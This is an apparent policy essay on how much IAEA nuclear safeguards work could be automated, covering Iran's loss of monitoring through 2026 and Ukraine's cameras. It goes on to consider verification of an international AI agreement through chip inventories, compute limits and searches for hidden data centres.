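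The best-known recent example is Iran, where the IAEA reported that inspectors, beginning in 2019, used complementary access at three undeclared locations, Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad, and found man-made uranium particles at each. Analysts could suggest where to look, but inspectors had to go there to collect the particles. The samples raised questions that took years to discuss. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024), Iran supplied information about the particles at one location. The agency stopped treating that matter as outstanding but did not change its assessment of what had happened there. Other questions were still open at the end of 2023, and the IAEA (2026) reported that it stopped all fieldwork in Iran in February 2026.

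The agency says it can't give credible assurance that a state has no undeclared material or activities without an Additional Protocol. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS (2026), also calls these protocols indispensable.

### Weighing the evidence on a state

The agency forms a state evaluation group of staff with the expertise to assess everything it knows about a state. The group also works out how the state could acquire material for a weapon, decides which safeguards measures to use, and prepares the yearly inspection plan.

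The group compares what the state has reported, what inspectors and instruments have found, and what other sources contain, such as news, trade data or information from other governments, to see whether they are consistent. If a state declares no work on enrichment, but its engineers publish papers on high-speed rotors and a company there imports unusually strong steel, each fact may have an innocent explanation. The group has to judge whether those explanations still hold for all the facts together, and whether to ask for a visit.

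Committees from across the safeguards department review the group's reports. A separate team reviews the evaluation again for a few states each year (three in 2023). The agency can then conclude that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities only if it has found no sign of diversion, of undeclared production at declared sites, or of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state. The statement for 2023 adds that the agency must have found nothing that would raise a concern "in its judgement". No formula determines how many small inconsistencies add up to a concern.

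The work can take a long time even without a scandal. Morocco's Additional Protocol entered into force in April 2011, and the IAEA first reached this broader conclusion on the country for 2024, more than 13 years later. Public documents don't show how much of the delay came from analysis and how much from waiting for information, so faster software might have shortened it a little or a lot.

The table sorts these tasks by the main reason people still do them. Several tasks have more than one reason.

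| Why people do it | Tasks | Would better AI or robotics change this? |
|---|---|---|
| The work needs someone on the spot | Servicing equipment, taking samples, checking buildings | Partly, where a robot is worth its cost |
| No sensor stands where the violation is | Visiting undeclared places | No, but AI could help choose the places |
| The evidence is rare and ambiguous | Questioning operators, evaluating states | Largely, if someone could test the AI well enough |
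| States want an accountable institution behind a finding | Drawing safeguards conclusions | No, but AI could prepare a draft |

### Could a robot go instead?

Robots can already do some work that used to require a person at the edge of a fuel pool, and they may be the only option where people can't go. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, inspectors found it practically impossible to verify the nuclear material at the damaged plant. A robot that tolerates radiation could get closer to that material than inspectors could.

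For most other tasks, cost is a bigger obstacle than technology. The agency took 600 environmental samples in 2023 and had 1,367 locations under safeguards, an average of less than one sample per location every two years. A sampling robot at each location would be idle nearly all the time. It would also need protection against tampering, because the operator controls the building, and a technician would have to visit when it broke down.

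The agency could instead ask a plant employee to take the swab while an inspector watched by video. This would be cheap, but the employee could wipe a freshly cleaned surface or swap the cloth off camera. The agency sends its own inspector mainly because it can trust the inspector, not because wiping a surface is difficult. A robot would help only if the agency could trust it as much as it trusts an inspector.

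The IAEA kept sending inspectors into the field during the COVID-19 pandemic. Some drove across Europe, and the agency chartered flights for others. It reported that its staff spent 2,136 days in quarantine in 2021, equal to nearly 15% of the 14,649 days they spent in the field that year, or about eight days for each of roughly 275 inspectors. It later reported 271 quarantine days for 2022.

The agency clearly didn't consider remote data enough to replace these visits. But in 2021 it could monitor only 148 facilities remotely, roughly one in nine of the places under safeguards. At the others it had to either visit or wait for the recordings. The pandemic is therefore strong evidence that the agency needed fieldwork at that time, but weaker evidence that fieldwork is necessary at a plant well equipped for remote monitoring.

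The published totals don't separate visits by purpose, so we can't tell from them why inspectors went to the 148 facilities that already sent data. A camera link could not have replaced inspectors who went to count fuel or take samples, but the agency could perhaps have postponed some trips if they were mostly to confirm what seals and images had already shown. The agency kept up the volume of work, with 3,042 field verifications in 2021 and 2,975 in 2022.

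### Could AI find what no sensor records?

Better image analysis can't recover information that a picture doesn't contain. The agency's satellite monitoring of North Korea shows how much analysts can learn from images, and the limits of what they can learn. In late 2023 they saw a strong, almost continuous flow of water from the cooling system of a new reactor at Yongbyon. In December they saw signs that the water was warm, which is consistent with the reactor having started up. They also saw a new annex that increased the enrichment plant's floor area by about a third.

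Yet the 2023 statement says that without access, the agency cannot confirm whether the facilities are operating, how they are designed or what people do inside. Warm water suggests a source of heat but doesn't show how much plutonium the reactor is making. An AI system could examine more images, notice the warm water sooner and compare it with that from other reactors, but it still couldn't see the fuel.

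AI could be more useful for deciding where to send inspectors. In a case like Iraq's, software that searched trade records and satellite images might have linked purchases of unusual equipment to construction at a particular site, so inspectors would have known which building to ask about.

A state would still have to let a drone in to take swab samples, and a government with something to hide is unlikely to admit a drone if it would refuse an inspector. Some states might prefer a machine because they could check beforehand which sensors it carried, whereas an inspector remembers whatever they see. That could make negotiations easier, but the drone would be visiting under the same right of access as an inspector.

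### Could AI weigh ambiguous evidence?

The case for leaving this analysis to people depends most on how capable AI is, so it could weaken fastest as AI improves. A group of analysts can't read every relevant paper in every language, and may settle too early on one explanation. An AI system could list rival explanations, work out what each would predict and search for evidence against the one the analysts favour.

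Such a system is hard to test because there are few known cases. If developers reconstructed the evidence from five past programmes and the system recognised all five, its true miss rate could still be as high as 45% at 95% confidence, by the same calculation as for surveillance software. The test could also overstate a large language model's ability, because its training data would probably include accounts of Iraq's programme and it might recognise the country instead of the pattern. Developers could disguise the cases or invent new ones, though invented cases have the same weakness as staged diversions.

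Some cases also remain uncertain because evidence is missing. In 2007 an attack destroyed a building at Dair Alzour in Syria. The agency judged it very likely that the building was a reactor Syria should have declared, and in August 2023 it had no new information to change this assessment. Sixteen years of analysis could not replace a visit to the building before it was destroyed. A more capable AI would have the same limited evidence, though it might express the uncertainty better or suggest whom to ask.

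These difficulties apply to people too. Human analysts have had no more real cases to practise on than software would, and the safeguards system they ran before 1991 missed Iraq's programme. The rarity of violations is a reason to distrust any single judge, human or machine, and to have an AI system and a group of analysts evaluate a state separately before examining why they disagree. Analysts who read the AI system's draft first may just look for reasons to agree with it.

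Software could also help with questioning an operator, for example by flagging an import document that appears to contradict an earlier letter. An inspector at the plant might also notice a locked door, a freshly painted wall or an engineer who looks to a manager before answering. People are not very good at judging from behaviour whether someone is lying, so physical details like the door and the paint are more valuable than the engineer's glance. Software could detect those details too, using a camera on the inspector's helmet, if the operator allowed it.

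### Who has to answer for a finding?

A finding against a state can have serious consequences. In June 2011 the agency's Board of Governors, made up of member states, voted to adopt a resolution calling on Syria to urgently remedy its non-compliance. Governments considering such a resolution want to know what the evidence is, who assessed it and whether the same standard applies to their friends and rivals. The accused state will look for a mistake, and it could easily dispute the finding if the agency could answer only that its model had assigned a probability of 87%.

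More accurate AI would not solve this problem, because accountability requires someone who can explain the finding, correct it and bear the consequences of an error. But accountability doesn't require a person to carry out every step. States already accept conclusions based partly on automatic measurements and statistical software, because the agency takes responsibility for those conclusions. In principle, the agency could also take responsibility for an evaluation written largely by AI, as long as its staff could trace each claim to the evidence and reject the draft.

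Some evidence suggests that states care about the method as well as the result. When the agency revised how it plans safeguards for individual states, partly by using new software, it consulted 25 members of its Board and explained that the change did not affect their rights and obligations. At the Board's June 2026 meeting, Australia thanked the agency for information on its use of AI and supported that use if it is responsible and secure. Australia's statement, *Agenda item 5(c): The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, 2026), does not specify which decisions it would want people to keep.

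The main danger is that human control becomes a formality. If only software has read the thousands of pages behind each conclusion, an official who signs conclusions for dozens of states a year would be formally responsible for them but unable to defend them. To prevent this, the agency could have a separate team redo some evaluations from the original evidence without seeing the AI's draft. It could start with its existing peer reviews, though these cover only three states a year, which is a small sample.

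### What the 2025 workshop said

In January 2025 the IAEA invited 30 outside experts to Vienna to discuss AI in safeguards. Its summary of the workshop states that AI "cannot replace IAEA analysts and inspectors nor recommend safeguards conclusions". "Cannot" could mean that AI is unable to do these things or that the agency must not let it. The summary supports both readings, but one has held up better than the other.

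Some of its statements describe what AI could do in 2025. It says that AI generates patterns from data but does not reason, that it doesn't distinguish correlation from causation, and that its ability to self-correct is still emerging. AI systems have since become much better at long chains of inference and at finding errors in their own work. Whether or not this counts as reasoning, the 2025 description is no longer a reliable guide to which analytical tasks they can perform, though the warning about plausible but false answers still matters.

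Other statements concern responsibility. The summary lists the need to keep human control of safeguards processes "and the resulting findings and conclusions". The case for human control doesn't depend on how often AI makes mistakes, so progress in AI hasn't refuted it. If the agency wants to keep defending this position, it should base its argument on accountability rather than the weaknesses of early-2025 models.

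The ban on software recommending conclusions needs a separate justification, because a recommendation leaves the decision to people, just as a junior analyst's draft does. The agency could reasonably worry that officials would follow software's recommendations too readily, but it would then need to show that they defer more to software than to a colleague's draft. The workshop summary doesn't make that comparison. It is also not binding policy. A disclaimer attributes the views to the participants, although the agency planned to use them in writing its internal AI rules.

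### Is it partly habit?

A sceptic could argue that inspectors keep some tasks because the agency has always sent people and its budget and standing depend on sending them. In April 2026 Grossi warned that a deal on Iran's nuclear programme without inspectors present would be "an illusion of an agreement" (Euronews, 2026). Two months later he said that supervision requires inspection and "there is no other way", according to Bernama's *IAEA Chief Says US-Iran Deal Grants Agency Access to Iranian Nuclear Sites* (2026). He may well be right, but he heads the agency that would do the inspecting. The agency's safeguards department also edited the workshop summary that calls its staff irreplaceable.

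Some tasks may have stayed with inspectors only because no one has yet built a tool to do them. Collecting camera recordings and checking spent fuel for Cherenkov light could both once have seemed to need a person, until someone built a tool for each. Legal tradition may also slow automation. Safeguards agreements give access to inspectors the state has approved, so replacing an inspector with a robot could require new arrangements even where the robot does the job better.

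Institutional interest doesn't fully explain why tasks stayed with inspectors, however. The IAEA has so few inspectors that it gains from any tool that frees them for other work, and it is seeking outside support for remote monitoring and AI analysis. But it could want more equipment and still want just as many staff.

In 2023 Iran withdrew its approval for several experienced inspectors, and the agency said this directly and seriously affected its work, especially at enrichment plants. That is hard to reconcile with the sceptic's view that visits are mostly ritual, because it would then matter little who made them. The case also shows a weakness of relying on people, since a state can exclude the inspectors who know its plants best. Software that preserved their knowledge, such as which valve was in a different position last year, would make such an exclusion less damaging.

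The agency could test the sceptic's argument that it sends people out of habit by running trial inspections at a plant in a willing state. Plant staff would introduce a few discrepancies, such as a false entry in the accounts, a pipe missing from the drawings and a seal on the wrong container. One team would inspect in person, and another would use only cameras, data links, a robot and AI analysis. If the remote team found as many discrepancies as the in-person team over many trials, habit would more likely explain why the agency sends people to that kind of plant. The trials would not settle whether people should visit undeclared places, because the agency has no equipment there to compare them with.

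## What happens when a state switches the cameras off?

The IAEA needs a state's consent to operate cameras there, just as it does to run trials. Iran once accepted some of the densest monitoring the agency has operated, then withdrew its consent in steps. By late 2026 the agency could not say how much highly enriched uranium Iran had, or where it was. In Ukraine, cameras and data links helped the agency keep track of nuclear material during the war because neither side removed them.

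### Dense monitoring under the 2015 deal

In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to limit its uranium enrichment in return for sanctions relief. The agency gained access well beyond ordinary safeguards. It installed the enrichment monitor at Natanz and placed cameras in workshops where Iran made and assembled centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Ordinary safeguards cover nuclear material, and a new centrifuge contains none, so inspectors would otherwise have had no routine right to watch these workshops. Iran also began to apply the Additional Protocol provisionally in January 2016.

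The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the following year. Monitoring continued, so the agency could report how far Iran had exceeded them. According to Crisis Group, Grossi told the Board in September 2020 that the agency was still verifying that Iran had not diverted declared material. Inspectors had just taken samples at one undeclared location and were due to visit another that month.

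### Recordings withheld, then cameras removed

On 23 February 2021, after about a week's notice, Iran stopped applying the protocol and the deal's other monitoring measures. Under a temporary arrangement, the cameras continued to run but Iran kept the recordings. If the two sides revived the deal, Iran would hand over the recordings, and the agency could check the signatures and review the missing months. In the meantime, the agency could not use the recordings to detect anything.

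In June 2022 Iran removed 27 cameras, which ended even this delayed form of monitoring. In 2023 Iran let the agency reinstall some in Isfahan, again without access to the recordings.

Under Iran's basic safeguards agreement, inspectors could still visit the declared enrichment plants and measure the uranium there. The agency therefore had good figures for the uranium in mid-2025, even though it had lost track of the centrifuges more than four years earlier.

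### The attacks and the partial return of inspectors

On 12 June 2025 Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June, the day of the planned visit, and the United States joined on 22 June. The agency stopped its verification work when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors. In a statement published by the IAEA (2025), Grossi said the suspension was complete and was the first since Iran's 1974 safeguards agreement. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation, and Iran's refusal to cooperate prolonged the interruption that the bombing had caused.

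The last good estimate of the stockpile dates from the day the attacks began. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60% uranium-235. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this more enriched material, and the agency estimated the other 8 kg from Iran's information and the plants' past operating records.

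A significant quantity of highly enriched uranium is 25 kg of uranium-235, or about 42 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. By that measure, Iran had between ten and eleven significant quantities. The timeliness goal for this material is one month, so by the end of July 2025 the agency was already telling Iran that a check was overdue.

Some inspectors returned that autumn. Iran and the agency agreed on procedures in Cairo on 9 September, and by mid-November inspectors had visited seven of the 13 declared facilities that the attacks had not affected, but none of the bombed ones. Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement on 20 November, after the Board passed another resolution, but continued to admit inspectors to some unaffected sites. By the end of February 2026 they had visited 12 of the 13. The last was a power plant in early construction with no nuclear material.

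These visits did not settle whether Iran had diverted declared nuclear material. On 29 January the agency warned Iran that it could not rule this out without reports on the bombed facilities and access to check them. Iran provided neither, so the agency lacked the basis for its usual yearly conclusion on Iran for 2025.

### The position in late 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the IAEA stopped its work there a second time. The agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) describes the first inspection after that, at the Bushehr nuclear power plant from 1 to 3 June.

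A memorandum signed by the American and Iranian presidents on 17 June briefly raised hopes of wider access. According to the Iranian news site Tabnak, which published a Persian text of the agency's November report, the two countries would decide what to do with the enriched uranium in a final agreement, for instance by diluting it in Iran under the agency's supervision. Donald Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July.

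By November, inspectors had visited only Bushehr since the renewed attacks. In its report that month, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, the agency repeated that it was "not able to conclude" that Iran had diverted no declared material. The agency lacked the evidence to rule out diversion, but it did not find that Iran had diverted any material.

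Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the IAEA also didn't know where the new Isfahan enrichment plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Iran had told the agency in February that the plant had also been attacked.

| Period | Monitoring in Iran | What the agency could establish | What it could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2016 to February 2021 | Cameras, enrichment monitor, Additional Protocol | Declared uranium, centrifuge production | Whether Iran had undeclared material |
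| February 2021 to June 2022 | Inspections of declared plants; Iran keeps other recordings | Declared uranium | Current centrifuge production |
| June 2022 to June 2025 | Inspections of declared plants; many cameras gone | Declared uranium | Number of centrifuges |
| June 2025 to February 2026 | Gradual return to unaffected sites | Material at the sites visited | Enriched uranium at the bombed sites |
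| March to November 2026 | Bushehr only | Material at Bushehr | Status of all other declared material |

### Why software cannot fill the gap

Review software can search millions of pictures, but it has none to search from the period when the cameras were off. To restore continuity of knowledge, inspectors have to establish a new baseline by finding the material and measuring it again.

Iran would first have to report what it has at each bombed site and what it believes the attacks destroyed. Inspectors would then check the agency's seals. Grossi said the first goal of any visit would be to do this and to find out whether material was missing, according to *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (Kelly, 2026). Where a seal was broken or missing, inspectors would have to weigh the container and measure the enrichment of its contents before new seals and cameras could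 protect a known quantity.

If inspectors found all 440.9 kg, they could largely close the gap for this stock, because they would know that Iran had not used it for weapons in the meantime. If they found only 380 kg, the missing 60.9 kg would be about one and a half significant quantities. Iran might say that bombs had burst some of the cylinders and scattered the uranium in the rubble. Samples from the rubble could support this claim, but inspectors might never recover enough uranium to show that all 60.9 kg was there.

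The work may also be physically difficult. *Iran seals uranium stockpiles, complicating US transfer plans* (Crissy, 2026) relays a June 2026 CNN report that Iran was collapsing tunnels and laying mines at access points around its enriched uranium. US intelligence sources thought this could help Iran claim that it couldn't reach the material. If the report is right, someone would have to clear mines and rock before an inspector could check a seal.

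Past centrifuge production is harder to reconstruct than a stock of uranium. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) states that the agency has had no access to the centrifuge workshops since February 2021, and so can give no information on how many centrifuges Iran has. Inspectors could count the machines in every hall Iran showed them and still not know how many were elsewhere.

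They could compare the count with records of production and of purchases of special steel or carbon fibre. They would probably get a range. For example, a workshop that made 50 to 150 rotors a month during three years without pictures would have made 1,800 to 5,400 in total. Checking the records carefully might only narrow that range, and Iran could have falsified them.

Iran could still help by handing over any surviving recordings from 2021 and 2022. Automated review could then search more than a year of footage quickly. For workshops without cameras after June 2022, there is no later footage to review.

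### What satellites still showed

Satellite images still gave the agency a partial view of Iran. An image from 9 June 2025, four days before the first attacks, shows a truck taking 18 blue containers into the tunnels at Isfahan. The agency suspects that the containers held highly enriched uranium, and estimates that more than 200 kg of the uranium enriched to 60% may be in the tunnels, according to CafeF's *Kho uranium làm giàu cao của Iran ở đâu* (2026), relaying AP reporting. Grossi called this a best estimate because inspectors could not check the material or its seals.

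In February 2026 the agency told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around the tunnel entrance, and asked to inspect the material inside. The vehicles could have been there to remove uranium, to repair the tunnels or to protect them from another attack. In March Grossi said there was no sign that anyone had moved the uranium. The agency also saw activity at Natanz and Fordow, Iran's two other main enrichment sites, but could not determine its purpose without access.

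In March 2026, satellite images showed damaged entrance buildings at Natanz, severe damage to a heavy water plant, and a damaged structure about 350 metres from the reactor at Bushehr. The images helped the agency judge which sites the attacks had affected, but not what had happened to the material inside.

Outside analysts also followed new construction. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, identified a large underground complex between Isfahan and Natanz. Fakti's *Iran Builds New Huge Underground Facility Between Isfahan and Natanz* (2026) reports that cleared ground first appeared in early December 2025, a road was visible by 11 January, and signs of tunnelling appeared on 3 April. By 24 November 2026 the images showed at least four tunnel entrances and a fence under construction. The institute could date each stage to within days or weeks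 but could not tell whether the site was for missiles, nuclear work or something else.

Better software might have found the cleared ground sooner. A visit would still be the surest way to find out what the tunnels are for, but the agency can't insist on one while Iran does not apply the Additional Protocol.

### Why remote monitoring worked better in Ukraine

Fighting also kept inspectors away from nuclear plants in Ukraine, but the agency already had cameras and other unattended equipment there when Russia invaded in February 2022. In March it lost the data links to Chernobyl and to Zaporizhzhia, Europe's largest nuclear power plant, which Russian forces had just occupied. The link to Zaporizhzhia failed again at the end of May and stayed down for almost two weeks.

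The cameras also store their pictures at the plant, so a broken link of this kind need not leave a gap in the record. The agency can retrieve the missing pictures once the connection returns, and two weeks is well within the three-month goal for spent fuel.

The agency's staff returned to Zaporizhzhia in September 2022 and have kept a presence there since, so remote equipment had to substitute for them for only about six months.

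Ukraine wanted the monitoring to continue, and Russia left the equipment in place at the plant it occupied. Both governments still cooperate with the agency on other urgent matters there. After the plant lost external power for the tenth time, in June 2026, they agreed to a seventh local truce to let crews make repairs, according to UN News' *IAEA chief underscores commitment to nuclear safety and verification* (2026). Backup power can keep cameras running during an outage, but only for a limited time.

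Iran's most sensitive material was highly enriched uranium in containers that trucks can move, whereas the Ukrainian plants mainly hold heavy, intensely radioactive fuel. The attackers also targeted Iran's enrichment plants directly, so equipment inside may not have survived even if Iran had wanted to keep it.

Comparing Bushehr with other Iranian sites avoids some of these differences in politics and law. Inspectors visited Bushehr in June, September and October 2026, while the same government, under the same safeguards agreement, kept them out of every other facility. In October they also prepared to verify spent fuel before its transfer to a new dry store, planned for 2027. Grossi welcomed Iran's help in providing the safeguards equipment the plant needs. Iran probably agreed because Bushehr is undamaged and much less sensitive than an enrichment plant. The agency had technology available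 for other sites too, but needed Iran's permission to use it.

### Is the interruption itself a warning?

A defender of remote monitoring could reply that the cameras in Iran worked as intended. A state that wants to divert material has to evade the cameras or switch them off, and switching them off alerts everyone. Without cameras, Iran could have built centrifuges unobserved and without giving that warning.

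This is partly right. The agency learned of the interruptions in Iran without weeks of image review. It had advance notice in February 2021, knew of the removals in June 2022 as they happened, and itself suspended work on the first day of the attacks in 2025. If a state gives no notice, a broken data link can also alert headquarters the same day.

Shutting out inspectors is stronger evidence of cheating when honest states rarely do it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance a state is cheating, and that a cheating state would shut out inspectors 90% of the time. If an honest state would do so only 5% of the time, shutting them out raises the chance that the state is cheating to 67%. If an honest state would do so 60% of the time, as it might in wartime, the chance rises only to about 14%.

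Iran has offered such an innocent explanation, arguing that attackers could use the information inspectors collect, as the Saudi newspaper Okaz reported in November 2026. Its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, also insists that the agency condemn the attacks before it asks to inspect the bombed sites, according to Republic World's *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections* (2026). A government that feared another attack would have reason to hide its uranium whether or not it wanted a bomb. The agency answers that a perceived threat doesn't suspend a legal obligation. That may be legally correct, but it doesn't help an analyst work out why Iran refuses.

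A warning also has to lead to action in time. The cameras Iran removed in 2022 were installed under the 2015 deal, and its basic safeguards agreement did not require them. When the Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, it cited Iran's lack of cooperation since 2019 over undeclared material. According to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the Board then put off reporting the finding to the UN Security Council to give Iran more time.

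France, Germany and the United Kingdom acted sooner, using the 2015 deal to restore earlier UN sanctions. These took effect on 28 September 2025, 30 days after the three countries' request, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. Iran does not recognise the sanctions.

The Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, for the first time in 20 years. The vote was 23 to three, with eight abstentions (IntelliNews, *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council*, 2026). New sanctions are unlikely because Russia and China have vetoes (AP, *World News September 10 2026*, 2026). In November the United States, Britain, France and Germany again pressed Iran to admit inspectors, saying there was no technical obstacle to access (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

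The agency detected the interruption at once, but states could not agree on a response that restored access. The referral came almost 15 months after the finding of non-compliance, while the timeliness goal for highly enriched uranium is one month. Neither sanctions nor two military campaigns had brought inspectors back to the bombed sites by the end of November 2026.

A future agreement could reduce the delay by setting the response in advance. It might require the state to admit inspectors within a week of a lost camera signal, and require the members to meet automatically if it refused. The rules would need an exception for accidents and attacks, such as temporarily moving the material to a site where inspectors could safely measure it. An AI agreement could include similar terms for data centres, though a determined government could still break them.

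## Which parts of an AI agreement could be checked automatically?

An inspectorate for an AI agreement would probably have to verify where the large data centres are, how many advanced chips they hold, what the chips compute, and whether a finished AI model meets agreed conditions. Instruments could do much of the counting and recording at data centres that a state declares. They would help much less with small data centres that a state hides, and people would still have to choose the tests for a model and judge the results. These are inferences from written proposals, calculations and a few laboratory experiments.

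Many of the proposals borrow from safeguards. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), an early catalogue, describes ten methods, from satellite images to chips that report their own location. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides the task into declared and undeclared activity, much as the IAEA does. For declared computing, inspectors would check that a model came from the work the developer reported and that it has the required properties. For undeclared computing, they would check that known data centres run nothing beyond the declared work and that nobody has hidden chips elsewhere.

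| What to verify | Nearest safeguards measure | Proposed AI counterpart | State of development | Steps that need a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the data centres are | Satellite images, open sources, visits to undeclared places | Satellite images, power data, chip sales records | In use for large sites, unreliable for small ones | Judging unclear sites and visiting them |
| How many chips they hold | Itemised lists, counting, seals, cameras | The same, plus chips that prove their identity | Counting is possible now; chip identity needs better security | First count, installing equipment, explaining discrepancies |
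| What the chips compute | Unattended monitors in enrichment plants | Network records, power sensors, re-running samples | Research and laboratory prototypes | Recording a trustworthy baseline, investigating alarms |
| Whether a model meets conditions | Laboratory analysis of samples (a loose match) | Standard tests on a model whose identity is certain | Identity checks are feasible; the tests are immature | Choosing tests and judging results |

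In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for AI counterparts to 24 IAEA tools and discusses three at length. Krawec rates the feasibility of a public database modelled on the agency's Open Source Information System as high, because researchers could build one without anyone's permission. Voluntary reporting by developers is rated medium. Krawec gives a low rating to a compulsory hardware inventory, modelled on the itemised list of nuclear material that a plant must submit, because no authority can demand it.

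The ratings measure how easily someone could start each check, and the checks that are easier to start tend to provide weaker evidence. A developer that breaks an agreement can leave the violation out of a voluntary report, and journalists may never hear of it. An inspector who counts the chips might find that some are missing.

### Counting chips

For an inventory, the operator would first declare every advanced chip by serial number and position, and the inspectorate would compare the list with the manufacturers' sales records. Inspectors would then visit, read the serial numbers on a random sample of chips, look for signs of tampering, seal the cabinets and install cameras. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that campaigns for a halt to the most powerful AI, considers such inspections possible almost immediately with current technology. They would require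 a detailed agreement on access, according to MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of its verification research.

Sampling keeps the first count manageable. If an operator declares 10,000 chips but has secretly moved 500 elsewhere, inspectors who check 60 positions at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one gap. If only 50 chips are missing, they need to check about 580 positions for the same chance. The sample size therefore depends on the smallest diversion that matters under the agreement.

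Keeping the count valid between visits would be harder than at a spent fuel pool. A crane may need 40 minutes to move a fuel cask, but a technician can wheel a server out of a hall in a few minutes and could carry a single chip in a bag. Cameras would have to take pictures much more often or cover the exits. Operators also open cabinets regularly to replace faulty parts, and each repair would break a seal. The agreement could let staff make repairs in front of a camera and show it the serial numbers of the old and new parts. Software could then read the numbers and compare them with the inventory.

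The inspectorate could also inventory chips automatically by sending each one a daily challenge. Each chip would hold a secret key, as the IAEA's cameras do, and use it to answer. A chip that failed to answer would be missing, broken or switched off, and someone would have to find out which.

Chips are easier to track than uranium in one respect, because few companies can make advanced AI chips, while many countries have uranium in the ground. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. An inspectorate could register new chips at a handful of factories and follow each one to its data centre. This would miss the millions of chips already in use, which states would have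 to declare when they joined the agreement.

A common objection is that these chips have many civilian uses. The same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, an analysis of arms control inspections published by Uppsala University, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari contrast the chips with sarin, a nerve agent with no civilian use.

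Nuclear material is a fairer comparison than sarin, because the same enrichment plant can supply a power station or a bomb, and safeguards let states use such plants under supervision. But inspectors can measure how far a state has enriched its uranium, whereas a chip looks the same whatever it computes. By counting chips, inspectors can tell that a state has exceeded its limit, but not that it has misused the chips it is allowed. Baker and colleagues propose supervising only work that occupies thousands of chips for several months, which would reduce the burden on civilian users.

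### How much compute is too much?

The IAEA can plan inspections around 8 kilograms of plutonium because the physics of a weapon does not change from year to year. A given amount of compute does not correspond to a fixed level of AI capability, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations.

The most powerful models of 2024 took about 10²⁵ operations to train, according to Wasil and colleagues. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10,000 chips perform 4 × 10¹⁸ and finish such a run in 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. If better algorithms halve the operations needed each year, then after three years 1,250 chips could train an equally capable model in the same time, and the original 10,000 could do it in less than four days. An agreement that kept its limit at 10²⁵ operations would by then permit training runs with eight times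 the operations needed to match the models it was meant to stop.

The parties could lower the limit on a fixed schedule, or let a technical committee do so. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect inspection rules for AI to need continuous revision because AI capabilities change over 6 to 24 months, whereas the chemical weapons procedures of 1997 still largely work. States might not agree on each revision, and a lower limit would bring more data centres under inspection.

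Automatic monitoring of declared chips would still work fairly well if the limit fell. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that the method works as well for a cluster of 1,000 chips as for one of 10,000, because the inspectorate monitors each chip individually, although a lower limit raises the total cost. A lower limit would weaken the search for hidden data centres most, because smaller ones are harder to find and more buildings could contain them.

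States could also try to limit research that improves algorithms, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how they might verify such limits. Instruments would probably help less here, because a researcher can work out an idea on paper and test it on a few chips. Inspectors would therefore depend more on interviews and informants.

### Finding data centres that nobody reported

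A large data centre is difficult to hide from satellites. It needs a big building, a strong power connection and rows of cooling equipment. The cooling equipment is the main feature that distinguishes it from a warehouse. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellite surveillance reliably detects sites above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. In the example above, a site just under this size could repeat one of the largest training runs of 2024 in about a month.

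Many AI chips are hard to locate, although supporters of verification are partly right that AI data centres are few and large. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research organisation Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate sites that hold 15% of an estimated 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources, so an inspectorate that received declarations and sales records should locate more. Epoch had already traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, though it did not always know which building held them.

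Even good records could miss a hidden site. If sales records were wrong by 1%, about 200,000 of the 20.2 million chips would be unaccounted for, enough to fill 20 data centres of 10,000 chips each. To detect a shortfall of 10,000 chips, the inspectorate would need records accurate to about one chip in 2,000. The IAEA has the same difficulty with measurement errors at large reprocessing plants.

Software could also search electricity data for signs of hidden data centres. If a building registered as a warehouse draws 9 megawatts day and night, the software can flag the mismatch, and an analyst can then check satellite images and building permits. Wasil and colleagues caution that such measurements may reveal only large violations, and that a state could evade them by putting the data centre inside a power station. To hide from satellites, it could build the data centre underground or release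 the heat into a large body of water.

Software could compare images and rank suspicious buildings, much as the IAEA hopes to do for nuclear sites. Someone would still have to enter a building to learn whether it contained AI chips, ordinary servers or machines that mine cryptocurrency. A state that had hidden the chips would have reason to refuse entry, so the agreement would need an equivalent of the IAEA's complementary access.

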